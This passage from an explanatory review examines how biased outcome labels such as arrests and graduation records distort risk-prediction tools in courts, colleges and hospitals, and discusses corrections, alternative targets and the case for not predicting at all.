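Any two of these are enough to calculate both error rates, but a false anchor can make the correction badly wrong. In the earlier example, half of group B had a true risk of 60% and a score of 18%, and the other half had a true risk of 20% and a score of 6%. If a developer assumed that the lowest-scoring people never reoffend and the highest-scoring people always do, they would conclude that *f* is 6% and *r* is 18%, and the corrected risks would be 0% and 100%.

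Wang and colleagues' procedure for estimating error rates gives the same wrong answer here. It treats a person's label as a probable mistake if the model's predicted chance that they have the opposite label is at least as high as its average prediction for people who do have that opposite label. It would count everyone in the higher-risk half of B who has no record as an uncaught reoffender.

In the Oregon data, even a model trained on the true outcomes gave nobody more than an 85% chance of a new chronic condition, so Guerdan and colleagues got poor results when they assumed that some people were certain to develop one. Combining the true population rate with the assumption that some people had almost no risk worked well. They could check these assumptions only because they had the true outcomes.

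### Why incident reports cannot correct arrest labels

A developer might try to correct each group's rearrest rate by dividing it by the group's arrest rate in police incident reports, which Fogliato and colleagues found to be 56% for White offenders and 42% for Black offenders.

But those rates are per incident, and correcting a recidivism label requires the rate per reoffender. If every reoffender committed one reported offence, the rates per reoffender would also be 56% and 42%. If every reoffender committed five, each with an independent chance of arrest, they would be 98% and 93%, and the groups would need almost the same correction. The incident reports do not identify offenders across incidents, so they cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

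The reports do not show which arrests were wrongful, so the false-record rate is also unknown. Developers would need other data, such as interviews linked to arrest records, to use the correction.

### Which methods have faced a real outcome?

Most researchers test their corrections by adding errors to labels they treat as true. This shows whether a method works when its assumptions about the errors hold, but not whether real records meet those assumptions.

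| Method and test | Source of the label errors | Standard for judging the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, five datasets | Simulated | Original recorded labels |
| Jiang and Nachum, digits | Simulated | True digits |
| Jiang and Nachum, five fairness datasets | Any errors already in the records | The same recorded labels |
| Boeschoten and colleagues, health | Real | Chronic conditions, another proxy |
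| Mikhaeil and colleagues, arrests | Simulated | Simulated behaviour |
| Mikhaeil and colleagues, diabetes | Real missed diagnoses | Blood sugar |
| Guerdan and colleagues, simulations and trials | Simulated | Simulated or original outcomes |
| *ProbLog4Fairness*, students | Real predictions by primed participants | Exam results |
| *ProbLog4Fairness*, photographs | Real annotation mistakes | Corrected labels |

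Only the tests on diabetes, students and photographs combine real errors with a direct measure of the intended outcome. In each, the correction used error rates that researchers had obtained by measuring that outcome, in the same data or in earlier studies. No test compares corrected arrest labels with actual offending, or corrected graduation labels with degrees that students earned later or elsewhere.

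## When is it better to change the target, or not to predict at all?

A model's target is the recorded outcome that developers train it to predict. Changing the target helps if the new record is equally accurate for every group, or at least closer to that than the old one, as when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced medical costs with chronic conditions as the target. Courts and colleges have fewer good replacements, because the more valid targets are often rarer or take longer to observe. If none is good enough, an institution has to consider making the decision without a prediction.

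### Replacement targets in criminal justice

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the law professor Sandra Mayson (2019) argues that courts should stop predicting "any arrest", because the average arrest is for an offence too minor to be much use to a judge and because unequal policing makes arrests a misleading measure of racial differences in offending. She would rather predict violent crime, but notes that the category is vague. It might or might not include burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving, and some people would worry as much about financial crime.

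Violent arrests appear to be a more even record of offending than arrests in general, at least in national data. They are also much rarer, as the figures for prisoners released in 2005 showed. The table shows why this rarity matters, using a hypothetical tool that flags 70% of the people who will have the outcome and 20% of everyone else.

| Share of people with the outcome | People flagged per 1,000 | Flagged people with the outcome |
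|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 420 (84%) |
| 10% | 250 | 70 (28%) |
| 1% | 205 | 7 (3%) |

The tool's error rates are the same in every row, but when the outcome is rare, almost all of its flags are false alarms. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded in 2018 that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. Mayson approves of that decision and argues that an agency in this position should not switch to predicting a more common event just because it is easier to predict.

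A related problem arises when a tool is used in a place where the outcome is rarer than in the data used to develop it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that in some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent recidivism is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's development data. Courts there detained too many people because the risk thresholds were wrong for the local population.

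Using reconviction instead of rearrest as the target excludes some wrongful arrests, but it still misses offenders who are never caught. Reconviction also takes longer to observe. If a person commits a crime near the end of a two-year window, the conviction may come after the window closes. Developers must then wait longer or count that person as not having reoffended.

Measures of desistance, such as whether a person offends less than before, can cancel out some differences in policing. Suppose two people each go from ten offences a year to five, and police make an arrest for 20% of the first person's offences and 10% of the second's. On average, the first person's yearly arrests fall from two to one, and the second's from one to 0.5. Both people's arrests fall by half, as their offending did.

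This works only if each person's chance of arrest per offence stays the same. Close supervision after prison could raise that chance and hide part of the improvement. Such small counts also vary a lot at random, and researchers need data from two periods. The time until a person's next arrest is simpler to measure but does not cancel out the difference in policing. If both people committed five offences a year, the first would go one year on average before an arrest, and the second two.

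### Replacement targets in education

Colleges use Navigate, a commercial tool for finding students at risk of dropping out, to predict different outcomes. According to Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, some predict whether a student will enrol again the following autumn, some whether the student will graduate within four years, and some whether the student will ever graduate. Re-enrolment is known within a year, but using it as the target means counting a student who takes a year off as a dropout. Eventual graduation is closest to what most students want, but a college can never be certain that a former student will not return and finish.

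A longer window and a broader definition of completion correct different errors. In the earlier example of two equally successful groups, it took both changes to remove the gap in graduation rates. But a model trained in 2026 on eight-year outcomes can learn only from students who started by 2018, and fees, courses and student support may have changed since then.

Counting completion at any institution adds no such delay. It requires linked records, which the researchers in Virginia already had, so it may be better to make this change first.

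Credits earned can be measured after a single term, but they depend on how many courses a student can afford to take. Suppose one student takes 30 credits in a year and another, who has a job, takes 18. If both pass everything, the first appears to have made much more progress. The share of attempted credits passed would be 100% for both, but it would not reflect the risk that the second student runs out of money before finishing.

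Later employment may be closer to the reason many students enrol, but it also depends on employers. If they hire fewer graduates from one group than equally able graduates from another, an admissions model trained on employment will learn that discrimination. A simple employment label would also count a graduate who went on to further study as a failure. Measures of performance at work have similar problems. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues note that sales figures don't measure whether an employee helps colleagues, and that students' ratings of their instructors are notoriously biased.

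### How much the choice of target changes who is selected

Sometimes several targets seem reasonable and nobody can show that one is best. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice matters, using the artificial public version of the hospital data. They trained three models to predict total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, respectively. For each model, they selected the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

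The patients selected by each model accounted for similar shares of all costs and illness, less than 5 percentage points apart. But the share of selected patients who were Black differed by more than 10 points. A hospital that compared the models only on costs and illness might conclude that the choice of target hardly mattered.

An institution can also combine targets. A tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to prioritize homeless people for housing adds up the predicted chances of three events within a year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking and at least four emergency room visits. Watson-Daniels and colleagues took a weighted average of their three models' predictions and searched for the weights that selected the most Black patients. Those weights were 5% for total costs, 0% for avoidable costs and 95% for chronic conditions, so the combined model was close to one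 that predicted chronic conditions alone.

This search maximized the number of Black patients selected, which is different from finding the patients with the greatest need. The researchers simulated a protected group of mostly middle-aged people, with one target that favoured younger patients and another that favoured older ones. Averaging the two predictions selected middle-aged patients, although neither model favoured them on its own. Combining targets can therefore raise a group's share of the patients selected without measuring need any better.

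The choice of target also affects individuals. For nearly 5% of patients, selection depended on how the researchers weighted the three targets. When they used a single target and compared models of almost equal accuracy, the corresponding figure was just above 1% for chronic conditions and just above 2% for total costs. The comparison is rough because the formulas the paper cites for the two kinds of figure have different denominators.

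If the programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would be the same under any weighting of the targets. Watson-Daniels and colleagues argue that a hospital can be more confident about prioritizing these patients. But if all three targets understated illness in the same group, the same people would be overlooked under every weighting.

### How developers choose a target

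Developers often choose a target because the data already exist. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) contrasts the textbook approach, in which a researcher defines a concept and then collects data to measure it, with data scientists' usual work, in which they must reuse whatever data are available. It draws on *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), which studied data scientists' everyday work and found that they define a problem gradually, adjusting their goals to fit the limits of the data and the model. Passi and Barocas asked why some problem definitions are chosen over others that seem ethically preferable, and concluded that reformers need to pay attention to this practical work.

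The pressure to predict a proxy is strongest when the event that matters is rare. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of who will have an accident. Accidents are uncommon, so the developers use speeding violations as the target, and safety improves much less than the state expected.

Coston and colleagues want developers to discuss such problems before they build anything. They object that many ethics checklists ask whether a team has done enough to release its model, which assumes that the team should release it. They propose starting with whether a model is appropriate at all, and group their questions into five parts:

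1. What is the decision, what is it meant to achieve, and which other decisions come before and after it?
2. Does the available outcome measure what the decision-maker wants to know? This part includes the oracle question described earlier.
3. Is there a plausible causal link between each predictor and the intended outcome?
4. How do the people, places and years in the training data differ from those where the agency will use the tool?
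5. How do the concerns about validity compare with other considerations, such as efficiency?

Their child welfare example shows how changing the target can add a problem without eliminating the original one. A second report to a child welfare hotline is a biased proxy for harm. Removal from home is a more serious event, but the agency observes it only for families it has investigated. Predicting removals instead would therefore introduce selective labels, and some label bias would remain because removal is an official's decision.

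The agency may also have more than one goal, such as preventing both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A model that predicts only one of these may look accurate but do poorly when judged on both.

Coston and colleagues only outline the protocol, leaving the detailed questions to later work with practitioners and the people affected. They acknowledge that no dataset will match its purpose perfectly, so the size of the mismatch is what matters.

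### What rules require

In 2019, Canada made impact assessments compulsory for algorithms that government agencies use. Coston and colleagues expect that a thorough assessment would have to consider validity, since an invalid tool may well do harm. But when they reviewed the UK government's Data Ethics Framework in 2022, it covered historical bias and selection bias but not proxy outcomes, so an agency could have followed it without asking whether rearrest was a good measure of crime.

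The European Union's AI Act prohibits some police uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act provides for impact assessments, transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses. Critics say the Act's exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to allow many of the practices it appears to restrict.

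Since December 2024, UK central government departments have had to publish records of how and why they use algorithms. Police forces do not have to, and by 2025 they had published only two such records.

Mayson found that US law gave no useful guidance on which measure of racial equality a risk assessment should satisfy, yet Pennsylvania law required the state's sentencing commission to create a risk assessment tool. Professional guidelines for employment tests address outcome data more directly. Those from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology advise analysts to be confident in a measure of job performance before using it to check a test for bias.

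### The case against predicting

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions should presume that "predictive optimization" systems are illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They identified 47 such systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and Navigate.

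The argument starts from the premise that a legitimate tool must at least deliver what its developers promise, which is usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A gap between the target and the intended outcome undermines the claim of accuracy and, if the gap differs by race, the claim of fairness. Social scientists also rely on proxies, but usually to study groups, whereas these tools make decisions about individuals.

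The gap is one of seven flaws. The others are:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision
- the training data may not match the place where an institution uses the tool
- many events in people's lives are hard to predict
- adjusting the algorithm cannot fix the causes of unequal errors
- people often have no effective way to challenge a decision
- people may change their behaviour to get a better score

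The researchers found at least some evidence of every flaw in all eight systems, but its strength varied. For Navigate, the evidence was partial or circumstantial for five of the seven flaws, including the gap between the target and the intended outcome. The researchers attribute such weak evidence partly to companies' secrecy and a lack of research.

Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense for label bias in particular, because they choose the target and have the best access to the data. But a developer who cannot measure crime may be unable to provide that proof, however carefully they work. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues demand more justification for a tool that imposes a burden, such as detention, than for one that offers an opportunity, and more when people cannot go elsewhere.

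They also accept that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative caused other serious harms. One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, in which a college sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among the applicants who meet it. This would avoid ranking applicants by a biased prediction, although the minimum standard could still introduce bias. They doubt that lotteries would suit bail, where equal treatment matters more. Another alternative is a set of explicit rules based on categories. An agency can debate such rules openly, but organized groups may lobby for rules that favour them.

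### Would judges do any better?

Mayson disagrees with critics who want courts to abandon algorithms. A judge who still has to decide who is dangerous will probably consider the same criminal record and bring biases of their own. It is also harder to find out why a judge considered someone risky than to inspect a published formula.

Mayson cites a 2016 review which found that structured assessments in probation and parole were more reliable and accurate than unstructured ones. This is limited evidence on label bias, because such studies generally check predictions against recorded recidivism. A judge who correctly adjusted for heavy policing could therefore seem less accurate than a tool that did not.

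Mayson's experience as a public defender in New Orleans shows how a person might allow for unequal policing when reading an arrest record. Police there arrested Black men so often that three past arrests meant little for a Black man, whereas three arrests of a White man were unusual and a sign of real trouble. A model that could not use race would treat the two records as equal. Mayson suggests letting the model use race, but a model can correct for a biased predictor only if the label it is trained on is accurate.

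Judges still take part in the decision when they use an algorithm. Mayson describes Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where judges in rural, largely White counties responded to risk scores differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents. As a result, the use of risk scores disproportionately benefited White defendants. Mayson acknowledges that the evidence for algorithms is not "watertight" and that they can do damage on a larger scale than any single judge.

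This disagreement is partly about what would replace the tool. Mayson's argument is strongest if a court removes the score but the judge still predicts the same event, and weaker if the court stops basing the decision on predicted risk. Mayson accepts this second possibility, and argues that if no available data fairly represent serious crime, there is no basis for predicting it by any method.

### Distorted records and real differences

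Mayson argues that the right remedy depends on why predictions differ between groups. One possible cause is distortion, as when police arrest Black people for marijuana offences much more often than White people even though both use the drug at about the same rate. The other is a real difference in how often each group commits the crime. Mayson stresses that a real difference does not imply an innate tendency to commit crime. Poverty and segregation can cause such a difference, and access to high-level finance jobs helps explain why White men commit so much large-scale financial crime.

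If the records are distorted, an agency can correct them, choose a better target or stop using them. Mayson prefers a new target to a statistical correction because agencies rarely know how large the distortion is. If racial groups do commit the predicted crime at different rates, better data will not remove the difference. Equalizing the predictions would make the tool miss more crimes in the group with the higher rate, and many of the victims would belong to that group too, because most crime occurs between people of the same race. Mayson would instead change how the court responds to the risk.

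An agency often cannot tell which cause is responsible, and both may be present. Mayson takes no position on whether the racial gap in violent-crime arrests in the COMPAS data reflects a real difference in offending, and the earlier evidence suggests that the answer varies by place. Mayson concludes that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that the state should not use force based on those risks. This rule would be easier to apply to drug arrests than to arrests for violent crimes, where the size and direction of the distortion are less clear.

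### Using scores to offer support

Mayson argues that courts should respond to risk with support where they can. Predicted risk is not a moral failing and cannot by itself justify punishment. Because crime and arrest are often linked to disadvantage, restraining people with high scores can worsen the conditions that put them at risk.

Some police officers and community representatives reached a similar view at a UK workshop that Jorgensen and colleagues organized. Thirty people, half of them from the police, discussed 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that rated the prediction of reoffending called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself more than to how the police might carry it out. Participants were more open to asking what would help a person avoid reoffending, such as housing or work. The organizers recruited mainly through a programme to reduce racial disparities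 in policing, so these views may not represent the police or the public.

Using scores to allocate support makes some errors less harmful, but label bias still affects who receives it. In the earlier example, half of each group of 1,000 had a true risk of 60%. Those people scored 36% in the heavily policed group A and 18% in group B. If a job programme fills 500 places by score, all of them will go to people in A. Some of those people will not need the help, which is much better than jailing them unnecessarily, but 500 people in B with the same risk will get no place. If the programme also involves close supervision, officers may detect more of its participants' offences, which would widen the gap between the groups in the next set of training data.

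A person at high risk will not necessarily benefit from help. To learn who benefits, a college or court would have to test the programme, and the results could take years.

Arrest data can be more useful for testing whether a programme works than for predicting risk. Suppose a court randomly assigns people to a job programme that lowers true reoffending from 40% to 30' in both groups, and that rearrests capture 60% of reoffending in group A but only 30% in group B. The rearrest rate would fall from 24% to 18% in A and from 12% to 9% in B. Both are falls of a quarter, which matches the true effect, so the court could estimate the relative reduction without knowing the recording rates, provided that the programme did not change participants' chance of being caught. But the fall would be 6 percentage points in A and only 3 in B. A court that used those figures to decide where the programme did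 the most good would favour group A, even though the true benefit was the same in both groups.
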